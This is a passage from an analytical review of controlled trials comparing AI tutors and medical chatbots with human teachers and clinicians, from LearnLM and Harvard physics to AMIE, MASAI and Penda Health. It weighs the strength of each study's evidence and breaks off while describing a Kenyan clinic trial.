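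When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Newer models have probably scored higher. OpenAI runs the test and sells some of the models, but even allowing for that, this is very fast progress on work that people are paid to do.

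The headline figure of 83% counts ties as successes. The judges preferred the professional's version in the other 17% of cases, and the figure doesn't show how bad the AI's worst mistakes were. Each task also comes with clear instructions and ends with a document, so the test doesn't cover working out what the client wants or dealing with what happens afterwards.

GDPval includes registered nurses and nurse practitioners, but no physicians and no teachers. OpenAI chose occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and education wasn't one of them. The closest occupation to school work is a category of social workers that includes those who work with pupils. The nursing tasks are limited to work a nurse can do at a computer. A high score is therefore good evidence that an AI could write a lesson plan or a discharge letter as well as most professionals, since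 these resemble the documents in the test. But GDPval doesn't test whether an AI can teach a class or care for patients in person.

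## Controlled trials with learners

Randomised trials that test pupils after tutoring can show how much they learned from it, which expert ratings can't. The results help show whether AI matches human experts only if some of the pupils had a skilled human teacher or tutor instead of the AI, because an AI tutor that beats a textbook may still be much worse than a good human.

### How much human tutors help

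The most famous figure for human tutoring comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), by the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He reported that the average tutored pupil scored two standard deviations above the average pupil in an ordinary class, higher than about 98% of that class. He called this a problem because hardly any school could afford a tutor for every child. People who promote AI tutors often present them as the solution.

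Bloom relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, who taught short units on probability and map-making over about three weeks. Some pupils learned in an ordinary class of about 30. Others were in a class of the same size that used "mastery learning", which meant taking regular quizzes and getting extra help with whatever they got wrong. A third group had a tutor for every one to three pupils, and also did the quizzes and corrections.

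Mastery learning raised scores by about one standard deviation without tutors, so perhaps half of the tutoring effect Bloom reported came from the quizzes and corrections. The tutored pupils also needed a higher quiz score to move on than pupils in the mastery class.

Later estimates are much smaller. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) pooled randomised trials of school tutoring and found an average effect of 0.37 SD. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) pooled 265 trials and found that large American programmes had effects on standardised tests a third to a half as big as the average across all the trials.

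Some of the drop comes from the tests. A test written for a three-week unit on probability measures nearly everything the tutor taught, while a state maths exam covers a year's work or more. Large programmes are also harder to run well, since they have to hire many tutors with less experience and their pupils miss more sessions. An AI that matched the tutors in a typical large programme could therefore fall far short of Bloom's two standard deviations.

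Software that predates LLMs may have come close to human tutors. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn compiled experiments comparing tutoring with teaching the same material without a tutor. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD on average. Programs that checked each step of a learner's working, and gave a hint when a step was wrong, raised them by 0.76 SD. Programs that checked only the final answer raised them by about 0.31 SD.

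The first two averages come largely from different experiments, with different learners and tests, so their closeness is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. Most of the experiments covered maths and science, where a program can check each step mechanically. Still, there was a good case for outcome parity in a narrow kind of tutoring more than a decade before ChatGPT. Schools did not replace their tutors, partly because many students "simply didn't want to use" such programs, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*.

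### AI against human tutors

One of the few direct comparisons with LLMs comes from Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Eedi is a British platform for practising maths, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks in five English-speaking secondary schools in the UK, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. It worked like this:

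1. A pupil got the first multiple-choice question in a short unit wrong.
2. If she was one of 91 pupils assigned to written hints, the platform showed her a hint about her particular mistake.
3. If she was one of the other 74, she had a text chat. The platform chose at random, for each session, whether a human tutor wrote the messages alone or LearnLM drafted them for the tutor to approve, edit or replace.
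4. She tried the question again, and later went on to the next unit.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one question right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because the pupil had to solve a new problem without help. LearnLM's lead there was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The team estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. This is decent evidence that pupils did not do much worse with LearnLM's drafts, and weaker evidence that they did better.

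The team didn't set a non-inferiority margin in advance, and a sensible one is hard to choose for this outcome. Axelsson's rule limits the margin to half of the human tutors' proven advantage over the cheaper alternative, which here was a hint. Human tutors beat hints by 4.5 points on the next unit, but the two groups' intervals imply that the true advantage could be from about −1 to 10 points. A trial can't show that an AI matches the benefit of human tutoring unless it clearly shows that human tutoring has a benefit.

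The tutors outperformed hints by about 26 points in getting pupils to correct their original mistake, and LearnLM's result differed from the tutors' by well under half that. But a pupil who has just discussed a question at length ought to get it right on the second try.

The tutors were all qualified teachers, and they had to be willing to send every message as their own. They approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later check found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Tutors changed the pace in about one draft in nine (44% of their edits), often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone, for instance by greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before.

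A pupil who has to explain an answer she already understands may well close the chat, so these edits could have made a large difference to learning. A teacher checked every LearnLM message before a pupil received it, so the trial can't support the claim in *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, by Stanford's SCALE Initiative, that the results suggest AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

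The platform also gave LearnLM the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Similar help improved GPT-4's replies in Wang and colleagues' study, so an AI tutor that has to find the misconception itself would probably do worse than LearnLM did.

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan at the University of Cambridge ran another comparison, in which students talked to the AI directly. According to News Anyway, they gave 149 sixth-formers maths problems harder than those in A-levels, the exams that English students take at 18. Each student had a human tutor, an AI tutor called Khanmigo Lite, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. Neither tutor was supposed to give away answers.

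After two 20-minute rounds, 5.8% of students with a human tutor felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI and 32% of those searching the web. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 3, 10 and 16 students. The AI group reported pushing themselves harder than the human-tutored group did. Between the rounds, students with a human tutor came to find the problems 0.39 points easier on a five-point scale, compared with only 0.16 points for those with the AI.

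The human tutors evidently made the work feel easier, but stress and effort are poor guides to learning, because struggling sometimes helps students remember more and sometimes only discourages them. A test some weeks later could show which happened here. McLellan finds it "difficult to see" how AI tutors will ever surpass teachers at helping students through academic challenges, but one session with one chatbot can't justify a claim that strong. The researchers themselves warn against assuming the same effect for other chatbots or teachers.

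A separate Cambridge study, published on 1 December 2026, found that teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. It also reports that the researchers consider the evidence for AI tutors lacking, though the British government plans to provide them to disadvantaged pupils.

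How much this counts against outcome parity depends on what "less effective" means. If experts judged the quality of the feedback, the study is a case comparison, like the transcript ratings. If pupils with human tutors scored higher on a later test, it is stronger evidence against parity than the LearnLM trial is for it, because the LearnLM trial never tested an AI working alone. The emphasis on feedback quality suggests the first reading. The study is consistent with the edits in the LearnLM trial, in that the AI usually had its facts right but was worse at deciding what the pupil needed.

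### AI against a well-taught class

The most impressive result for an AI working without supervision comes from a Harvard physics course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in which students solved problems together under an instructor's guidance. Active learning of this kind usually works better than a lecture, so this was a fairly demanding test of the AI.

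Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial in which 194 students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. The groups swapped between the AI and the class in the second week, so each student's results with the AI could be compared with their own results in class. The average score on the test after the lesson was 4.4 with the AI and 3.6 with the class. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, students gained more than twice as much with the AI, relative to what they knew beforehand, and they typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson instead of 60.

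The students were highly selected, but the result is hard to dismiss. The instructors had refined the course over many years, and the students learned more in less time without anyone checking the AI's messages.

The trial changed both the teacher and the format, though. The students with the AI had a tutor to themselves and worked at their own pace, while the students in class shared an instructor with many others. Bloom's experiments suggest that one-to-one help from a human tutor would also produce a large gain. The AI did better than an instructor teaching a whole class, which could be extremely valuable, but it might still have done worse than the same instructor tutoring one student.

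The instructors also did much of the planning for the AI by writing its instructions for each lesson and breaking the material into steps. An AI that had to plan the lessons itself would have had a harder job. The trial covered only two lessons, with a test straight after each, so it couldn't measure what students remembered at the end of term or how many would still have used the AI diligently in the tenth week.

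### AI against studying without it

A larger trial in Turkey shows how an AI can improve pupils' work without improving what they know. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils in 50 classrooms at one high school. The teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised with one of two chatbots or with their textbooks and notes, then took an exam without help.

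One chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away answers. During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

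Many pupils with GPT Base apparently asked for the answers, so they got less practice at working them out. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but its users showed no clear gain on the exam despite much higher practice scores. If a human tutor would have raised those exam scores, GPT Tutor was not as good as one.

The chatbots used GPT-4. A current model would explain the maths better and make fewer mistakes, though that could also make copying its answers more tempting.

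Access to AI doesn't always hurt learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compared undergraduates who studied a new topic with and without it. Those with AI scored 0.25 SD higher, and the gain was still there a week later. They also spent less of their time writing and more of it looking for information, which may be why they learned more. A pupil practising algebra has less to gain from extra information, because she mostly needs to work through problems herself.

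### The Maryland trial

The largest university trial found that access to an AI assistant lowered grades, but the assistant may have contributed little to the drop. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the professor selected.

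In sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower, or about 4 points out of 100. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Students with access also took part much less in online course activities (by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparison). The estimated grade loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

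A loss of 0.37 SD is very large for any educational programme. But only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and around 40% of those used it just once. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) argues that one would expect no effect from so little use, and that the finding is implausible on its face.

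A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant had harmed only the 14.6% of students who opened it, a drop of 4.12 points across all students would mean each user lost about 4.12 / 0.146 ≈ 28 points out of 100, enough to make a good student fail. Most users asked a few questions and left, so the assistant can't have caused the whole drop directly.

Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, suggested another explanation in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). Students may have taken the assistant as a sign that AI was acceptable and turned to other chatbots. That is possible, but the trial would then have measured the effect of a professor appearing to endorse AI, not the effect of AI tutoring.

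Chance is another candidate. Although the trial had thousands of students, it randomised only 30 professors, and professors differ in how generously they grade. Suppose that their average grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, in the same units as the results (an invented figure). The difference between two groups of 15 professors would then have a standard error of

0.4 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.15 SD,

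even if nobody used AI. A gap of 0.29 SD would be only about two standard errors from zero. Comparing professors who teach the same course reduces this problem, but it also leaves fewer professors to compare.

The drop in participation raises a similar doubt, because professors decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online. Playtech reports no significant difference in the share of assignments students handed in or in how often they met deadlines. The same pattern would appear if the professors with the assistant had set fewer online activities.

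Even if the drop in grades is real, the trial is not evidence that AI tutors teach badly. Only two professors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer. Nearly three quarters of the requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial does show convincingly that most students will ignore an AI tutor they have no particular reason to use.

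### Pupils who don't log in

Young children can ignore an AI tutor even when the school sets time aside for it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American primary pupils, most of them from poor families. The schools were supposed to provide at least two half-hour sessions a week, and the company behind the tutor considers half an hour a week the minimum for it to be useful. Among children who were meant to use the tutor alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Average use, including those children, was about 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second.

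Other children had a helper who checked in with a small group, kept the children going and fixed technical problems, but didn't teach reading. In one district the helpers were middle school pupils. Their talking took up about half of each session, yet the children still spent more time on the AI tutor than those working alone, by 1 minute a week in one district and 4.4 in the other. They also read 71% to 80% more stories, but their reading scores did not improve, presumably because they were still doing so little.

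Both groups had the same AI, so the trials don't compare it with a reading teacher, but they do show why a fair comparison has to count children who never log in. Suppose an AI tutor and a human tutor both raise a child's score by 0.3 SD if she attends regularly, and 90% of children attend regularly with the human but only 50% with the AI. The average gain is then 0.27 SD with the human and 0.15 SD with the AI. A school would be right to prefer the human, even though the AI teaches just as well. In Robinson's trials, the children who used the AI alone tended to be stronger pupils already.

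Better design might keep more pupils working. The Hechinger Report describes a trial by Angel Chung and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, with nearly 800 Taiwanese high school students learning to program in Python. All had the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the others, a separate algorithm chose each problem based on how the student had handled earlier ones and what they had asked the tutor.

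After five months, the students with personalised problems scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. They had also practised about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the others, so the extra practice may explain much of the gain. These students had volunteered for an optional course that could help them get into university, and less motivated students might have responded differently.

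Chung's team equated the gain with six to nine months of schooling, although she admitted that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". Such conversions vary widely. Barshay reports that the organisation behind a study of another AI tutor, Goblins, equated 0.11 SD with three months. At that rate, the 0.15 SD gain in Chung's study would equal about four months. Neither group in her study had a human teacher in place of the AI, so even a much larger gain would not be evidence that the AI matches human teachers.

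### Human teachers with AI help

AI can also help human tutors teach better. Researchers at Stanford built Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to a human tutor during an online chat. Susanna Loeb, one of the researchers, explained in *What Happens When an AI Assistant Helps the Tutor* (Langreo, 2024) that ChatGPT would just give the right answer when they asked it how an expert tutor would respond to a child who thought 10 − 7 was 5. They got better replies by studying how expert teachers respond to mistakes and telling the AI which of seven strategies to use. The tutor could choose the strategy.

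In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 American primary pupils, 66% of those whose tutors had an AI tool mastered a topic, compared with 62% of those whose tutors didn't have it. Among pupils with weaker tutors, the gain was about 9 percentage points. Tutors with the tool more often asked children to explain their thinking. Weak tutors are common in large programmes, so the tool could be an effective way to improve them. Every pupil had a human tutor, so the trial doesn't show how the children would have done with the AI alone.

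University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports a similar benefit for written feedback. In the trial, 354 students revised their essays after getting comments that teaching assistants had written either alone or with suggestions from an AI tool. The AI-assisted comments led to better revisions. The effect was large, roughly 0.5 SD, or about the gap between the 50th percentile and the 70th. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements and corrected the other 12%.

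However, students who revised better may not have become better writers. They had the comments in front of them while revising, much as the Turkish pupils had a chatbot while practising. A new essay written without comments would test learning better.

AI can also get teachers to do work they would otherwise skip. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Princeton in which teaching assistants received AI drafts of optional feedback. The assistants gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often, and students did not rate it as less useful. Even mediocre comments may help a student who would otherwise have received none.

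Giving teachers an AI can also harm their pupils' learning. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a ten-week trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. About half the teachers got a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, which they used mostly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found lessons somewhat less enjoyable, interesting and important. Average achievement didn't change, but it fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

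Weaker tutors gained the most from Tutor CoPilot, while weaker teachers did worse with the Turkish assistant. This may be because the two tools replaced different work. A tutor using CoPilot was looking at a particular child's mistake and had to choose between replies, so she kept thinking about the child. A teacher who asks for a complete set of notes can skip thinking about the lesson. Alp Sungu, who led the Turkish study, suspects that strong teachers revise the AI's drafts and weak ones use them as they are. This is a guess, because nobody watched the lessons or analysed the materials. Results for subgroups are also often unreliable. The teachers without the assistant were free to use other AI tools, so the trial compared two ways of using AI.

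### How close the trials come to testing a replacement

To show that an AI could replace a skilled tutor, a trial would have to leave the AI unsupervised, compare it with a skilled human doing the same job, and run for months. None of these trials does all of that. The LearnLM trial compared the AI with expert tutors, but experts also checked the AI, and pupils could switch between the two from one session to the next. Harvard's AI worked unsupervised, but it taught each student for only one lesson and was compared with an instructor teaching a whole class. Ennion and McLellan compared an unsupervised AI with human tutors, but only for 40 minutes, and asked students how they felt.

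None of the trials that lasted for months compared the AI with a skilled human doing the same job. In Maryland both groups had their usual professor, in Taiwan both had the same AI tutor, and the American primary pupils used the same reading program whether or not a helper sat with them. A months-long trial with that comparison may exist, since the SCALE Initiative's catalogue of research on AI in schools listed 166 randomised trials in November 2026, but none is among the trials people most often cite as evidence that AI can match teachers.

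The trials with the strongest results for AI also measured narrow outcomes, either how learners did on the next maths question or how they did on a physics test straight after the lesson. The LearnLM team warn that their result is limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where there may be no single right answer and no list of known misconceptions to give the AI.

A proper trial would be expensive, partly because human tutoring helps less than Bloom thought. Suppose a good large programme raises scores by 0.2 SD, in line with the later reviews. With a margin of half that, a trial needs about 1,600 pupils in each group for 80% power, or about 800 if earlier test scores explain half of the variation. Even then, the organisers would have to pay human tutors to work with 800 pupils for most of a school year, whereas only 74 pupils in the LearnLM trial had any tutoring.

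## Controlled trials with patients and the public

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if several other things go right. She has to describe the problem well enough for a doctor or an AI to recognise it, trust the advice and act on it, and then the treatment has to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients describe their problem well enough, an AI correctly diagnoses 95% of those, 70% of patients follow the advice, and treatment works for 80% of those who do. The AI then helps

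0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 43% of patients.

An AI that never made a mistake would help only 45% of patients. Persuading 90% of patients to follow the advice would do much more, raising the figure to 55%.

Lack of trust may well limit how much chatbots help patients. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. But this research mostly measured intentions, which are a poor guide to what people do when they have a real symptom such as chest pain.

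### Where the diagnosis gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. For each scenario, participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

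The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. They also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs.

| Who named a relevant condition? | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| LLM given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| LLM in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
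| Participant, after talking to the LLM | under 34.5% |
| Participant without an LLM | roughly 45% |

(The last figure is an estimate. It follows from the finding that people without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.)

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points at the stage where the LLM had to name a relevant condition, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer.

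The first loss came partly from people leaving out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in 7 of those the participant supplied more symptoms later. The LLMs were also inconsistent. Two people described the bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

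The second loss happened because people couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the LLMs' suggestions at random. Some of the drop also happened because a shorter list has fewer chances to include a correct answer.

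Neither the LLMs nor the participants reliably chose the right level of care. The LLMs alone were right in 56.3% of cases, so many people would have received the wrong advice even with perfect communication. Participants were right about 43% of the time with or without an LLM, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". This fits the results on naming conditions but slightly overstates how well the LLMs judged urgency.

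The participants weren't ill, and they were paid £2.25 each. Someone with real symptoms might answer questions more carefully, or might be too frightened to. The study also had no group that talked to a doctor, so it can't show how far the LLMs fell short of one. A doctor interviewing the same people would miss some information too, but probably less, because a large part of medical training is learning to ask about what patients haven't mentioned.

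The 2024 models are long out of date. Newer ones would do better alone, but that may not help people much, since the models' scores on matching MedQA questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. Tests in which LLMs played the patients didn't predict the participants' results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people.

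*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relied on Bean and colleagues' figures for the gap between an LLM alone and people using one, which suggests that no similar study with newer models was well known by then. Some newer tests had no human participants. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors and sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers set up a test affects how often models appear to fail at triage. This is plausible, but that study had no human participants either.

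### Letting the AI ask the questions

If people leave out important symptoms, an AI could ask for them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app, who described their symptoms to a chatbot based on Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses.

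The team counted a list as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the user later reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing versions averaged 27.6% higher accuracy than the ordinary one. Two of them asked the standard questions that medical students learn and were right in 77.5% of cases, not significantly more than the 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. A developer could therefore recover some of Bean's first loss just by changing the chatbot's instructions.

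The team also had clinicians read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists of possible diagnoses. The AI's lists had about 2.6 times the odds of including the right diagnosis, compared with the clinicians' lists. Both worked from the same text, so the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or look at a rash. When the clinicians were confident in their diagnosis, they did about as well as the AI. The AI did better when they were unsure, which is also when a doctor in a clinic would have asked another question.

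Only 1,228 participants, or about 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician. The accuracy figures leave out people who got better at home, so the study can't show how often the AI would have alarmed them needlessly. It also didn't test whether users understood the list or acted on it sensibly, the steps where Bean's participants lost the most accuracy.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE had done better than primary care doctors when both interviewed actors by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried a newer version with 100 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess between April and November 2025. The same hospital supplied the emergency records for the earlier comparisons.

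The patients had booked urgent appointments at the hospital's primary care clinic. The study worked like this:

1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient had a text chat with AMIE, which took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.
2. A physician watched the whole chat by screen-sharing and could stop it. Afterwards, she talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.
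3. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient as usual.
4. Eight weeks later, three doctors went through the patient's records to settle the final diagnosis.

The supervisors had to stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to end it. They never stopped one, but they stepped in with comments three times: once to check that a patient's symptoms weren't an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming.

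Physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, which is reassuring but compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so at a 3% rate a physician would have needed to stop more than 40 chats. The patients were also at lower risk than average, because staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The study therefore didn't test the ability to recognise less obvious emergencies, which ChatGPT Health lacked in the Mount Sinai study.

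Most patients rated AMIE well for politeness, listening and explaining, and their attitudes to AI improved after the chat. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Physicians who read the transcripts rated its empathy higher than the patients did. Expert ratings of an AI's bedside manner, including those in the earlier study with actors, may therefore be too generous.

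AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician. Its top three suggestions included the diagnosis in 75%, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%. Those figures may be somewhat inflated, because the clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. In surveys about 44 visits, clinicians who had seen AMIE's material said that it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of cases. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so AMIE could have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. Its accuracy was slightly higher for those patients, though they may have had easier problems.

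Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians' without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. They guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses, so the blinding didn't work very well.

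The clinicians had a large advantage because they could examine the patient, look up old records and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. It is impressive that AMIE came close to doctors who had all that, and it may have proposed many of its extra tests because it lacked this information. But with only 98 patients, a non-significant difference doesn't establish parity, and the researchers hadn't set a margin for how large a difference would still count as parity.

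Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues describe similar precautions for other chatbots that talk to patients. A physician has to rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the health insurer Alan, within 15 minutes. Staff monitored every message from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contacted patients if a reply was unsuitable or someone seemed to be in danger. These studies also report few interventions, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of how patients would fare without this oversight.

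### Breast screening and a formal test of "not worse"

The Swedish MASAI trial is a much better model for showing parity, though it tested image-reading software instead of an LLM. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

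The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a woman's scan is judged clear and before her next one is due. Some grow after the scan, but others are visible on it and the readers miss them. If AI made the readers careless, this rate should rise. The trial was designed to test whether it rose by more than a set margin.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an early safety analysis of 80,033 women in which readers found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The ratio was 1.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 1.5), just short of statistical significance (P = .052). The trial's design matters because this result is inconclusive as evidence that AI helps readers find more cancers, but would be enough to show, within any reasonable margin, that AI doesn't lead them to find fewer.

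The later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, no significant rise in false alarms, and 44% less reading for radiologists. If each scan normally gets two readings, a 44% cut means that nearly nine in ten scans went to just one radiologist.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be up to 18% higher with AI. That result would show non-inferiority with a margin of 20% but not with one of 10%. An increase of 18% would mean about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, which looks tolerable when readers using AI also found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening. Women who care more about false reassurance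 than early detection might disagree.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, since some would never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Still, interval cancers are only a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, the outcome that matters most, and measuring deaths would take many more years.

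MASAI is good evidence that, for most scans, one radiologist with AI can replace two working without it. It doesn't show that AI can replace both radiologists, because a radiologist looked at every scan.

### Insulin doses by voice

Some medical work is difficult mainly because somebody has to keep doing it. A person with type 2 diabetes who starts long-acting insulin usually begins on a low dose and raises it every few days until her morning blood sugar reaches the target range. Working out the next dose is easy, but clinics rarely have the staff to call each patient that often.

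Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, randomly assigned 32 adults to usual care or to a voice-based AI application that helped them adjust their insulin doses at home. Patients with the AI took a median of 15 days to reach the best dose, compared with more than 56 days for those with usual care. They also took their insulin more reliably (83% adherence compared with 50%).

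The difference in speed is large enough to be convincing even in such a small trial, but 32 people are far too few to detect a rare and dangerous overdose. The AI also didn't have to diagnose diabetes or decide that the patient needed insulin. Its advantage probably came from being available every day, so a nurse who phoned each morning might have done just as well.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

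Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often have no senior doctor to ask. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds, and the officer can ignore the signal.

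Michigan Public (2026) reports one visit where AI Consult seems to have worked. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and says she would normally have sent him home. After the AI checked her work, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. AI Consult couldn't have heard the sound itself, so the diagnosis depended on her examination as well as the AI's check.

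Penda has published two separate studies of the tool. The first, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), was a quality-improvement study of about 40,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But reviewers identified the errors from written records, and a tool that prompts officers to write better notes can make care look better than it was.

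PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced a randomised trial in March 2025 to test AI Consult more rigorously. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription.

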